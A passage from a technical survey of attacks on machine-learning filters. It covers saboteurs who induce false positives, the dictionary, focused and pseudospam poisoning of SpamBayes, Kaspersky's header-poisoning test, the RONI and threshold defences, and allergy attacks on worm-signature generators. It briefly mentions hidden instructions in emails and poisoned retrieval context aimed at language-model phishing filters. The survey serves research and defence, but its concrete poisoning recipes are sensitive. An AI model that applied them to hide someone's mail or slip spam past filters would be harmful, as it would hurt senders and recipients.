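| 2% | 0.46 | 0.38 | Flag | 0.38 |
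| 5% | 0.6435 | 0.1965 | Ignore the word | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.96 | −0.12 | Ignore the word | 0.20 |
| 20% | 1.58 | −0.74 | Ignore the word | 0.20 |

Above s = 4.9%, the defender's best reply is to ignore the word. The filter uses no other feature, so all the spam then passes and utility falls to 0.20, the same as with no filter. A defender who notices the sabotage and responds correctly therefore loses at most 0.31 in utility per message. The loss can exceed that if the defender keeps flagging the word, and at s = 10% it would be better to switch the filter off.

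The saboteur needs to alter only 29 of the 570 legitimate messages to reach this point, while spammers would have to remove the word from 156 of their 320 messages to make it useless to the filter. The difference comes mostly from the penalties. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message were also only −1, the saboteur's threshold would be 51% instead of 4.9%.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) finds a similar threshold for a defence that makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on untampered inputs. If the defender expects fewer than 17% of inputs to be adversarial, the undefended model gives more correct answers. That figure assumes equal penalties for errors on tampered and untampered inputs, so it doesn't apply to mail.

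In practice, the defender won't know s. Suppose there is an even chance that a saboteur is altering 10% of the legitimate messages that lack the word, and otherwise nobody is. The expected right side is then 0.33 + 6.27 × 0.05 = 0.6435, just above 0.64, so the defender should ignore the word. Ignoring the word when there is no saboteur loses 0.31 per message, and flagging it when there is one loses about 0.32. In this example, only the probability of a saboteur multiplied by the share of messages altered matters, so a 25% chance of a saboteur who alters 20% leads to the same decision. A spammer could therefore benefit from persuading the defender that a saboteur exists, without altering any legitimate mail.

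What happens next depends on the saboteur's motive. Someone who wants a rival's newsletters blocked gains nothing once the filter ignores the word, and will stop if altering mail takes any money or effort. The filter's best response is then to flag the word again, which makes sabotage worthwhile again. Someone who wants spam to pass has succeeded once the filter ignores the word, and has a reason to keep altering legitimate mail so that the filter keeps ignoring it.

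The example is probably close to the worst case for a defender, because all the evidence comes from one word. A filter that used 54 words could ignore one and still have the other 53, and the saboteur would have to insert several words to do the same damage.

### What a saboteur should imitate

In the example, the saboteur inserts a word that is common in spam. This attack could fail against the 2004 filter or ACRA, because both infer that a spammer would have disguised a message that looks like spam.

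The filter of Dalvi and colleagues treats this inference as certain. It gives zero probability to a spam message that naive Bayes would catch and that the spammer would gain by disguising, since Adversary would always have changed it. In the word-adding test, the adversary-aware filter blocked no legitimate messages at any of the three penalties, while naive Bayes blocked one or two. ACRA gives such spam messages a very low weight rather than zero, because its simulated attackers don't all make the same choice. Naveiro and colleagues use this low weight to explain why ACRA has fewer false positives than naive Bayes.

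A newsletter stuffed with crude spam words could therefore get through, since no competent spammer would send a message like that. The saboteur would do better to imitate disguised spam, keeping the suspicious words and adding a few innocent ones as a spammer would. Against the 2004 filter, the saboteur could instead use so many spam words that innocent ones could not offset them. Adversary in that game can add only about 20 words per message, so if 20 innocent words would not save the newsletter, the filter stops treating it as possibly disguised and classifies it as ordinary spam.

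This gives the defender some protection against crude sabotage, but only as long as spammers disguise their mail. If many don't, the defender has to restore the weight given to undisguised messages, and crude sabotage works again. Saboteurs who make newsletters look like disguised spam also help spammers who use the same disguise, because the two-class rule then requires more evidence before it flags such messages.

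### What the defender can find out

A defender can't detect a saboteur just by counting suspicious words. In the one-word example, a saboteur with s = 10% raises the proportion of messages that contain the word from 35% to 40.7%, but so would an increase in spam from 40% to 47.6% of all mail. The defender should ignore the word if there is a saboteur, but has more reason than before to flag messages containing it if spam has increased, because the left side rises to 0.76 and the right side falls to 0.29.

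Checking some of the flagged messages by hand would settle the question. About 9% of them are legitimate when nobody interferes, compared with 21% when the saboteur is active and 6% after the increase in spam. A sample of a few hundred should be enough to tell these apart. A defender can therefore estimate the share s, as long as people look at what the filter blocks.

The saboteur's utilities are much harder to estimate. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what they know about the classifier, which changes they can make, and what they want. It proves that, for linear classifiers, an observed attack doesn't determine these three characteristics. Even if the defender knows any two of them, some value of the third will always make the attack the attacker's best choice. So a newsletter full of spam words might come from a saboteur who understands the filter or from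 a marketer who badly misunderstands it.

The defender may not need to recover the attacker's exact objective. Choi and colleagues searched for attackers who would have produced the observed attacks, then built defences against them. These defences achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the true attacker. On synthetic data, the method also recovered the attacker's objective almost perfectly when the classifiers used quadratic curves instead of straight lines. But their defender has the original of every altered input and knows the general form of the attacker's problem, whereas a mail filter receives only the altered newsletter, possibly with no sign that anyone altered it.

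To classify the next message with the two-class rule, the defender needs only the probability of each alteration, which they can estimate from labelled mail. The saboteur's motive matters when predicting how the saboteur will react to a changed filter. A defender could reasonably begin with estimated frequencies and simulate the saboteur's reasoning only when considering such a change.

Computing time is another limit. With n words there are 2^n possible messages, and an unrestricted attacker could have started from any of them. If the attacker can add only one word, there are at most n + 1 possible originals, but ACRA still simulates an attacker for each one, 1,000 times in the timed tests. The two-class rule needs a second set of simulations for innocent originals, which roughly doubles the computation if saboteurs have about as many options as spammers.

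Naveiro and colleagues saved time by sampling only some of the originals. Sampling half of them halved the time for a typical message and lowered accuracy from 0.919 to 0.905. With a tenth, accuracy fell to 0.841 and the filter missed 37% of spam, although the false positive rate was still only 0.016. False positives stayed low because this version flags a message only when the estimated spam sum exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. In the two-class rule, the threshold would include the innocent sum, which is also an estimate. If the sample missed the originals that a saboteur had used, the threshold would be too low and the filter would block the altered mail. An implementation would therefore need a safety margin for the innocent sum too.

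### Later Bayesian models

Later work in this tradition has made the methods faster and more general, but it has not developed the sketch for innocent instances. Ríos Insua and colleagues make the attacker's utility depend on the assigned label, the true class and the attack, so it can represent an attacker who profits when an innocent message is blocked. For classification, however, they use ACRA and keep its restriction to malicious instances.

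In the 2020 version of *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues used sampling instead of a full list of originals. The defender simulates clean instances and attacks on them, then keeps the originals whose attacked versions resemble the instance it received. The attacker's utility for harmless classes is again zero.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) allows an attack to alter inputs from every class. It describes the attack as a channel, a probability distribution p(x'|x, θ) over altered inputs x' given the original input x and the model's parameters θ. The channel does not include the true class, so the attack can alter a harmless input as easily as a harmful one.

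The defender can use the channel either to reason back from each arriving input to its probable originals, as ACRA does, or to train the model on simulated attacks. Adversarial training, the standard method of training on worst-case alterations, is a special case of the second approach in which the defender is certain about both the attack and the model's parameters. On images of handwritten digits, a strong attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended model from 96% to 6%. A model trained on a mixture of attacks was still 70% accurate, and the better of the two methods that reason back to the originals was 81% accurate. But the methods that reason back need the whole training set and a lot of computation for each input, so Arce and colleagues concentrate on training.

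Digits have no harmless class, and an error on a 7 is as serious as an error on a 3. The channel also doesn't include the attacker's payoffs. A defender could build a model of sabotage into it, but would have to decide separately which innocent instances are likely targets. The most promising next step may be to rerun the original ACRA spam experiment with a simulated saboteur and the second sum included.

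### Zero-sum and worst-case models

Other models include attacks on innocent instances whether or not anyone has a reason to make them. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains what the defender loses. With the utilities from the one-word example, the attacker gains 10 when the filter blocks a legitimate message and loses 1 when the message arrives. Any attacker who can alter legitimate mail is therefore a saboteur in this model, and the defender does not have to estimate the motive separately.

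*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier objection that zero-sum models are often too pessimistic. A fraudster, for example, wants money from stolen account details, which is not simply the opposite of what the filter's owner wants. The paper classes the 2004 game as zero-sum, but the game's utilities don't fit that description, because Classifier loses at least 10 in utility when it blocks a legitimate message and Adversary gains nothing.

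In their own model, Benfield and colleagues give each player a separate objective. The defender trains a classifier first, and the adversary then generates data to fool it. If several choices are equally good for the adversary, the defender assumes the adversary will make the most damaging one. The model explicitly allows the adversary's data to belong to either class, so it can represent a saboteur without making the game zero-sum. The modeler still has to decide how much of the adversary's data is innocent, and in the one-word example that amount determined whether the filter was worth having.

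Whether a zero-sum game includes sabotage depends on the attacker's available actions as well as the payoffs. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020), the attacker chooses only their own malicious actions and earns a reward when these go undetected. Harmless events follow a fixed distribution, and the defender must keep the false positive rate below a limit set by how many alarms staff can inspect. The model therefore doesn't cover a saboteur who alters harmless events to push the false positive rate above that limit.

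Worst-case models drop the attacker's payoffs altogether. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which the risk of a classifier f is

L_r(f) = E[ sup 1{f(x') ≠ Y} ],

where Y is the true class of an instance X, and the supremum runs over all x' within distance r of X. In words, the classifier gets an instance wrong if any permitted alteration would make it wrong. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) likewise counts an error whenever an alteration can push a point into the opposite class. An innocent instance close to the boundary therefore counts as an error just as a malicious one does, unless the defender applies the worst case to malicious instances alone.

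This approach covers induced false positives completely, but it assumes that every instance near the boundary is under attack. If anyone can add or remove one word, the one-word filter misclassifies every message, because each spam message could lose the word and each legitimate message could gain it. The filter's utility would be −6.4, so the defender should ignore the word, which gives a utility of 0.20. That is good advice if a saboteur can reach more than 4.9% of the legitimate messages that lack the word. If nobody is tampering, ignoring the word lowers the defender's utility by 0.31 per message.

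The distance r limits how far an attacker can change each message, but for a mail filter, limiting how many messages an attacker can reach may be more useful. If a saboteur could alter at most 3% of the legitimate messages that lack the word, and spammers did not alter theirs, the filter would still achieve 0.32 in the worst case. The defender should then keep flagging the word, whatever the saboteur's motive.

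## Spam filters damaged through their training mail

ACRA and the two-class rule both start from word frequencies in clean mail. Spam and legitimate mail both change over time, so a working spam filter has to keep learning from the mail that arrives. Anyone who can write to its users can therefore influence those frequencies. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed how much damage this can do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin, both also open source, use much the same method.

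### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records whether a token occurs in a message, not how often. The raw spam score of a word w is

P(w) = p_S(w) / (p_S(w) + p_H(w)),

where p_S(w) is the share of the spam in the training set that contains w, and p_H(w) is the corresponding share of the legitimate mail. The score is 1 for a word that occurs only in spam, 0 for a word that occurs only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 for a word that is equally common in both.

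A word that has occurred in only one message would get a score of 0 or 1 on very little evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value x:

f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. By default x is 0.5 and s, the strength of the pull, is 1.

To classify a message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent tests:

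I = (S + 1 − H) / 2, with S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w)).

Here χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom for each word used, and H is the same as S but with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). S is close to 1 when the words suggest spam, and H is close to 1 when they suggest legitimate mail. The filter labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to search through a mixture of spam and good mail to find it.

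In their scenario, an organisation trains one filter on everybody's mail and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and the filter always trains on the attack mail as spam. This label does not protect the filter. The attack mail is unsolicited and may contain ordinary advertising, so a careful user would be right to label it as spam. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, points out that correctly labelled poison survives an inspection that would expose a false label at once.

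### The dictionary attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a huge number of ordinary words. After training on it, the filter counts those words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate messages that use them.

Rare words are the easiest to corrupt. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word in question:

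| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Raw score before | Raw score after | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 19 |
| Common | 50 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |

Both words are ten times as frequent in legitimate mail as in spam, but the rare one's score is based on only 22 messages. The pull towards 0.5 changes these scores by less than 0.02. A word that has never appeared in the training mail is even more vulnerable. Its score starts at 0.5, where the filter ignores it, and a single attack message raises it to 0.75. Names of people, products and projects are often new to the filter in this way.

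The best attack message would contain every possible word, because adding a word either helps the attacker or makes no difference. For a fixed number of attack messages, including one word does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score normally raises the score of every message that contains it. Including every possible word is impossible in practice, so the attacker uses a dictionary.

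Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found two exceptions. The first arises because the formula for P(w) treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely even when the training set is lopsided. With the default settings, if spam outnumbers legitimate mail by more than about seven to one, including a very rare word in the attack email can give that word a lower score than leaving it out. The second comes from the band between 0.4 and 0.6. When a word's score rises into or out of the band, the score of the whole message may fall, although this cannot happen if the message has more than 150 words outside the band. Neither exception protects the defender much, because the first requires extremely unbalanced mail and the attacks in the experiments succeeded despite the second.

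The experiments used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, 92,189 emails built around mail from the energy company Enron. The main training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Nelson and colleagues compared attacks using an English dictionary of 98,568 words with attacks using lists of the most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. They also simulated an impossible message that contains every word. The table combines their results with those in Nelson's dissertation, which added the shorter Usenet list. The middle column shows results for 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, and the last column shows results for 204.

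| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified (101 attack messages) | Attack tokens relative to all original training mail (204 attack messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 96% | |
| 90,000 from Usenet | 37% | 6.4 times |
| 25,000 from Usenet | 19% | 1.8 times |
| 98,568 from the dictionary | 18% | 7 times |

At this point, according to Nelson and colleagues, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The shorter Usenet list used about a quarter as much text as the dictionary and did as much damage, because it includes the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

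The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack, because the attacker's messages contain more than three quarters of the text. Halving the numbers in the last column shows that the 101 dictionary messages contain about three and a half times as many tokens as the 10,000 original messages together.

A size limit is therefore an obvious precaution. When the paper appeared, Mason (2008) suggested in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens. Under a limit of 5,000, an attacker would have to split the dictionary into 20 parts and send about 2,020 messages to use every word 101 times. The attack mail would then make up 17% of the training set instead of 1%. Nelson notes that splitting the dictionary can still work, but so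 many messages would be much easier to notice.

### Hiding one message

An attacker who wants to hide only one message can use the focused attack, which doesn't need the dictionary. The attacker guesses words the message will contain and sends spam full of them. A contractor who wants to hide rivals' bids might use the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a common template, the contractor can copy most of the wording from it.

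A partial guess is often enough. Suppose the filter judges a message by ten rare words like the one in the table above, and the attacker has put some of them into 101 spam messages:

| Words guessed, out of ten | Message score I | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Legitimate |
| 3 | 0.07 | Legitimate |
| 5 | 0.36 | Unsure |
| 8 | 0.92 | Spam |
| 10 | 0.99 | Spam |

The spam scores of the words that the attacker failed to guess fall slightly, from 0.091 to 0.089, because the training set now contains more spam without them. The scores of the guessed words rise far more, from 0.09 to 0.83.

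In the 2008 experiments, Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and started from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of a target's words was enough to change the label of 60% of the targets. Nelson's later tests used only targets with more than 100 tokens, and the attack worked better. One of them used training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which 1%, or roughly ten, were attack mail:

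| Share of the target's words guessed | Labelled legitimate | Unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The mail program determines how useful an unsure label is to the contractor. If unsure messages stay in the inbox, the customer will probably still see the bid, so the contractor needs to guess most of the words. If they go to a separate folder that nobody reads, guessing half of the words is enough.

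Automatic messages are easier to guess than business letters. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to hide the emails that the online voting system Helios sends to voters. Some of these emails carry the password voters need to vote, and Helios takes no further action if a voter doesn't respond. They built 115-word spam messages by alternating words from the Helios templates with typical spam words. They then trained BogoFilter on these messages one at a time, testing it after each one on 12 genuine messages from four fictional elections. Even when they had first trained the filter on their full collection of ordinary mail, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough to push an election email above BogoFilter's spam threshold of 99%.

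Jonker and colleagues assumed that the voter labels every attack message as spam. BogoFilter can also supply these labels itself, since it has an option to train automatically on its own classifications. Once it labels the attack messages as spam, it learns from them and becomes more likely to label the next one as spam.

The danger is greater when many people share a filter. Jonker and colleagues point out that an attacker could open accounts with a large email provider, send the attack messages only to those accounts and report them as spam. This could then affect voters who never received an attack message. The researchers did not test this on Gmail because they feared that even their crude experiment might hide emails about real elections.

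### Harmless-looking mail trained as legitimate

The same learning method can also make a filter too lenient. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox, which the dissertation describes in detail as "pseudospam". The attacker sends messages with the headers of a planned spam campaign but harmless text, for example from newspaper articles, books or ordinary mail. A user who sees no advertising in them may label them as legitimate, or may not bother to correct the filter when it lets them through. The filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail, and later lets through the real campaign, which has the same headers.

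In the experiments, each attack message combined the text of a legitimate email with the headers of a chosen spam message. Before the attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of the target spam as spam. That share rose to more than 80% when attack mail made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages. The attack had little effect on other mail. The filter still caught other spam, which had different headers, and it became, if anything, less likely to mark legitimate messages as spam, because the attack mail contained the same kind of words.

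The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues would class pseudospam as an integrity attack and the dictionary and focused attacks as availability attacks, although all three corrupt the filter's training. The pseudospam attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to get the mail labelled as legitimate, and Nelson admits that this makes the case for it less compelling. The problem disappears if the attacker can report messages directly. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, mentions spam groups that marked large amounts of their own spam as "not spam" to influence Google's filter.

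Nelson also tested what happens when users recognise pseudospam and label it as spam. The filter then missed more ordinary spam, up to nearly 15% if unsure labels are counted, but legitimate mail was still largely unaffected. The dictionary attack also puts legitimate words into mail labelled as spam, but it affects legitimate mail much more, probably because every message contains the whole word list. Each pseudospam message was only about as long as a normal email, so any given rare word appeared in only a few of them. The increase in missed spam may come from the formula for P(w), since extra "spam" without typical spam words makes those words look rarer in spam and lowers their scores.

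### What happens to the newsletter

The sender described at the beginning of this reference, who fills ordinary newsletters with phrases common in spam, can make the filter either block legitimate mail or let spam through. Suppose the training set contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. One of the phrases occurs in 20 spam and 2 legitimate messages, and a word for the newsletter's subject occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate messages. If 101 employees of one organisation subscribe, a single issue can add 101 copies to the training set.

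| Label in training | Score of the spam phrase | Score of the subject word | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.09 | The filter may block the newsletter itself |
| Legitimate | 0.17 | 0.02 | Later spam with the phrase is more likely to pass |
| Spam | 0.98 | 0.83 | Later legitimate mail on the subject is more likely to be blocked |

If the filter blocks the newsletter and never trains on it, the only damage is the induced false positive. Subscribers who find the newsletter in the junk folder and mark it as legitimate correct the error, but they also weaken the filter's evidence against spam. If they leave it there and the filter trains on its own classification, it becomes more likely to classify other senders' mail about the same subject as spam.

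Correctly labelling the mail "legitimate" helps spammers here. In the dictionary attack, the correct label is "spam", and it leads the filter to block good mail. Better labelling alone therefore cannot solve the problem, although the label determines which kind of error follows.

The lenient filter may not be wrong. As long as the newsletters keep coming, the phrase is weaker evidence of spam than before, just as a defender facing enough sabotage should ignore the suspicious word in the one-word filter. But after the newsletters stop, the filter keeps the phrase's low score until newer training mail corrects it. A spammer could send the newsletters until the filter is retrained, then stop and use the phrase in spam.

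### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on each new message would affect the filter before adding the message to the training set. In the original version, the defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on 50 other messages. After repeating this five times with different samples, the defender discards the new message if it increases errors too much on average.

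This defense could keep all dictionary attack mail out of the training set without excluding any ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so the defender could set the cut-off between those two values.

A larger test in Nelson's dissertation confirmed RONI's success but also found a drawback. With 1% dictionary mail in a training set of about 1,000 messages, the unprotected filter labelled only 66% of legitimate messages correctly, and RONI brought this back to 95%. But RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary training mail. When nobody was attacking, it lowered the share of legitimate mail labelled correctly from about 97% to 95% and raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%. Under the 2004 game's heavy penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the extra errors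 on that mail could outweigh the benefit of catching more spam.

RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. With full knowledge, the attack still caused the filter to label 66% of the targets as spam, compared with 86% without the defence. RONI can only detect harm to the messages in its test sample, which can't include the rival's bid because it has not arrived yet. RONI would probably miss most pseudospam too, since that attack affects only a future campaign with particular headers.

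RONI also requires a lot of computation, because the defender has to train and compare several filters for every new message. It can slow down learning too. When users correctly report a new type of spam that resembles legitimate mail, training on it may cause some errors at first, so RONI may reject it. This could help spammers who disguise their spam well.

The other defence leaves the poison in the training set and moves the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so the order of the messages may survive even if all the scores shift upwards. The defender trains the filter on half of the training mail, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

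g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t).

The value of g is close to 0 when the threshold t is low, because few spam messages score below it, and close to 1 when t is high. The defender sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower unsure range.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam at any stage of the dictionary attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount as unsure. But even with 1% attack mail, almost all spam became unsure too, because the attack had made the two classes harder to tell apart as well as shifting the scores. This result would largely suit a spammer who wanted to be read, since users would have to look through the unsure messages to find their legitimate mail. Moving the thresholds would also do little against a focused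 attack, which changes the score of one message and leaves the others roughly the same.

### Poisoning and current mail filters

People have long argued about whether spammers do any of this. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) noted that opinions followed commercial interests, with companies that sold other kinds of filter saying that poisoning worked and the makers of Bayesian filters saying that it didn't. In that dispute, "poisoning" also included adding innocent words to spam to get it past the filter. Mason wrote in 2008 that a similar attack had been public since 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it.

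Nelson was less sure, and reprinted four emails from 2006 to 2010 that consisted of disconnected words and advertised nothing. Three contained many rare words, as a dictionary attack would. Nelson called this strong evidence that someone may have been attacking colleagues' filters, but had not seen enough such mail to poison a large provider's filter. However, meaningless text is weak evidence of a motive, since a spam program that failed to insert its advertisement might produce the same thing.

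Large providers still learn from their users. Google told the Daily Dot that Gmail relies on machine learning "powered by user feedback" to catch spam. An attacker has to compete with the feedback of all the other users, so a dictionary attack takes much more effort than in an inbox of 10,000 messages. A focused attack on a rare name might take less effort, because few other messages contain the name.

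The most detailed test on a newer commercial filter is Kaspersky's attack on its own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails until the company's main filter can check them again. It uses technical headers, including their order, the message identifier and the name of the sender's mail program. The network gets its training labels automatically from the main filter's verdicts.

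Securelist describes an attacker who wants a rival company's mail held back. The attacker copies the rival's header style, adds obvious advertising or known phishing links to the body, and sends the messages to Kaspersky's clients. The main filter correctly labels them as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns that the rival's headers are suspicious. This is a focused attack that uses headers instead of words, and it doesn't depend on a user making a mistake.

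The simple version of the attack required about 5% of the training data. For a training set of 100 million emails, that means 5 million attack messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. A more precise version needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages. Some mail programs put the sending time in the message identifier, so the attacker could use a timestamp from the new model's planned release day. The model then held back mail the rival sent that day.

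Precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model flags) stayed almost the same in both versions of the attack, so these usual measures of quality did not reveal it. One probable reason is that the test data contained the same proportion of poison as the training data, so flagging the forged headers counted as correct. The rival's real mail would also be a small part of the total, so wrongly flagging it would barely lower precision.

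Kaspersky had more success comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. It measured the difference between the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. This detected most of the attacks, but it failed when the attacker used a timestamp a year in the future, because the poisoned model behaved normally until then. The harm in each case is smaller than with SpamBayes, since DeepQuarantine only delays a message unless the main filter later finds a reason to block it, though a delay may still make a bid miss its deadline.

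Research on mail filters from 2025 and 2026 focuses more on the messages a filter classifies than on the messages it learns from. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still cites the SpamBayes experiments for poisoning, alongside several studies of words added to spam. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three general-purpose language models as filters against attacks that don't change the filter itself: hidden instructions in the email, rewritten text and messages in several languages.

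*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) poisons a message filter to make it more lenient rather than cause false positives. The attacker chooses a word and tries to make it look legitimate to a classifier trained on 979 text messages. To do this, the attacker deletes some of the spam that contains the word and duplicates some of the legitimate messages that contain it. For the word "your", the attack removed 8 of the 161 spam messages containing it. An attacker with this access could presumably reverse the procedure to make a harmless word look like spam. But someone who can only send mail cannot delete training messages, so the threat comes more from insiders and intruders than from spammers.

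Attackers may also be able to influence newer filters without any retraining. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) describes a filter that retrieves some of the user's past legitimate emails and gives them to a language model along with the new message and reputation data about its links. This context is meant to reduce false positives, which are common when language models judge email without it. An attacker who could get harmless-looking messages into the collection of past emails might make a later phishing email look familiar, as pseudospam does, and those messages would take effect as soon as the filter retrieved them. The dictionary attack has no obvious counterpart here, because the filter retrieves only legitimate mail and spam full of ordinary words would not be in the collection. An attacker is more likely to cause a false positive through the reputation data, if they can get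 a legitimate sender's domain reported as malicious.

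## Detectors led to write signatures for harmless content

SpamBayes combines the evidence from many words, so one corrupted word rarely gets a message blocked. A signature detector, by contrast, stores patterns, such as strings of bytes, and blocks any input that contains even one of them. If an attacker can get the detector to store a pattern from ordinary traffic, it blocks all traffic with that pattern until somebody removes the signature.

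Analysts used to write most signatures by hand. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread too fast for that, so researchers built systems that write signatures automatically:

1. The system collects suspicious traffic. This may be everything that reaches a honeypot (a decoy machine that legitimate users have no reason to contact) or everything from a machine that has been probing the network.
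2. It looks for byte strings that many of the suspicious samples share.
3. It passes these strings to a filter at the edge of the network, which blocks whatever matches.

Copies of a worm usually share some bytes, because they all have to exploit the same software flaw. But most of these systems never check whether the shared bytes have anything to do with an attack.

### The allergy attack

In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006, in Zamboni and Kruegel, eds.) described an attack on systems that write signatures automatically. The attacker sends traffic that looks suspicious but contains a pattern from normal requests. The system writes a signature for that pattern, and the network then blocks legitimate users. Chung and Mok tested the attack on a system called Autograph and analysed the designs of eight others.

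Autograph treats a machine as a scanner after the machine makes too many failed connection attempts. From then on, it stores whatever that machine sends over successful connections to the same type of service. Once it has enough data, it splits the stored traffic into blocks and turns the most common blocks into signatures, one at a time in order of frequency, until the signatures cover a set share of the traffic.

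To block a web page, the attacker first makes a few machines look like scanners, for example by having them contact random addresses. These machines then connect to the web server normally and send the request a browser would send for the page. They don't have to exploit any flaw in the server.

During a training period, people compile a list of harmless blocks that Autograph must never use as signatures. Chung and Mok gave it a list containing every block from the requests for their three target pages and five related pages. They attacked with random fragments of those requests. A fragment that starts in the middle of one listed block can produce a new block that extends into the next. Neither listed block contains the whole new block, so the list doesn't exclude it.

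In each round, two machines sent 30 different fragments 50 times each. Autograph produced a signature in at least eight of ten rounds when the fragments were at least as long as its minimum block, whatever the other settings. It received only the attack traffic, without the scans and worms that reach a real network. Chung and Mok expected that an attacker could outweigh this other traffic by using 20 machines and more repetitions.

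The attack was imprecise. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer without affecting other browsers. This would suit an attacker trying to take a server offline, but not one trying to make a single page disappear unnoticed.

Detecting real attacks more reliably makes the allergy attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A system called FLIPS writes a signature only after a monitor on the server has caught a real attack, and this monitor raises no false alarms. FLIPS then searches the recent suspicious requests for the one most similar to the attack code and uses it as the signature. It measures similarity as

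2C / (S_1 + S_2),

where C is the length of the longest string that the two have in common, and S_1 and S_2 are their total lengths.

Chung and Mok devised a two-message attack on FLIPS. The first message is a harmless 475-byte request followed by 100 bytes of rare characters, which make it look suspicious. The second is a real attack with a copy of the first message in place of its code. The monitor stops the attack, and FLIPS saves about 1,000 bytes of it. The saved bytes have a similarity of 2 × 575 / (575 + 1,000) = 0.73 to the first message, the best match available, so the first message becomes the signature. When an ordinary user sends the same harmless request, it scores 2 × 475 / (475 + 575) = 0.90 against the signature, well above FLIPS's blocking threshold.

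One of the systems analysed, Vigilante, appeared to be immune. It replays the attack in an isolated environment, identifies which properties of the input made the program go wrong, and blocks only inputs with those properties. A harmless request doesn't have them, no matter how often an attacker sends it. But Vigilante has to monitor the attacked program as it runs, which slows a server down considerably, and a device with access only to network traffic can't do this.

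### Checking new signatures against normal traffic

One defence is to compare each new signature with a stored collection of normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much. This should catch a signature that blocks every request from a popular browser, but it takes time. Using five days of web traffic, a system called Polygraph needed up to ten minutes to produce signatures from a fairly small set of suspicious samples, and a worm keeps spreading while the system works.

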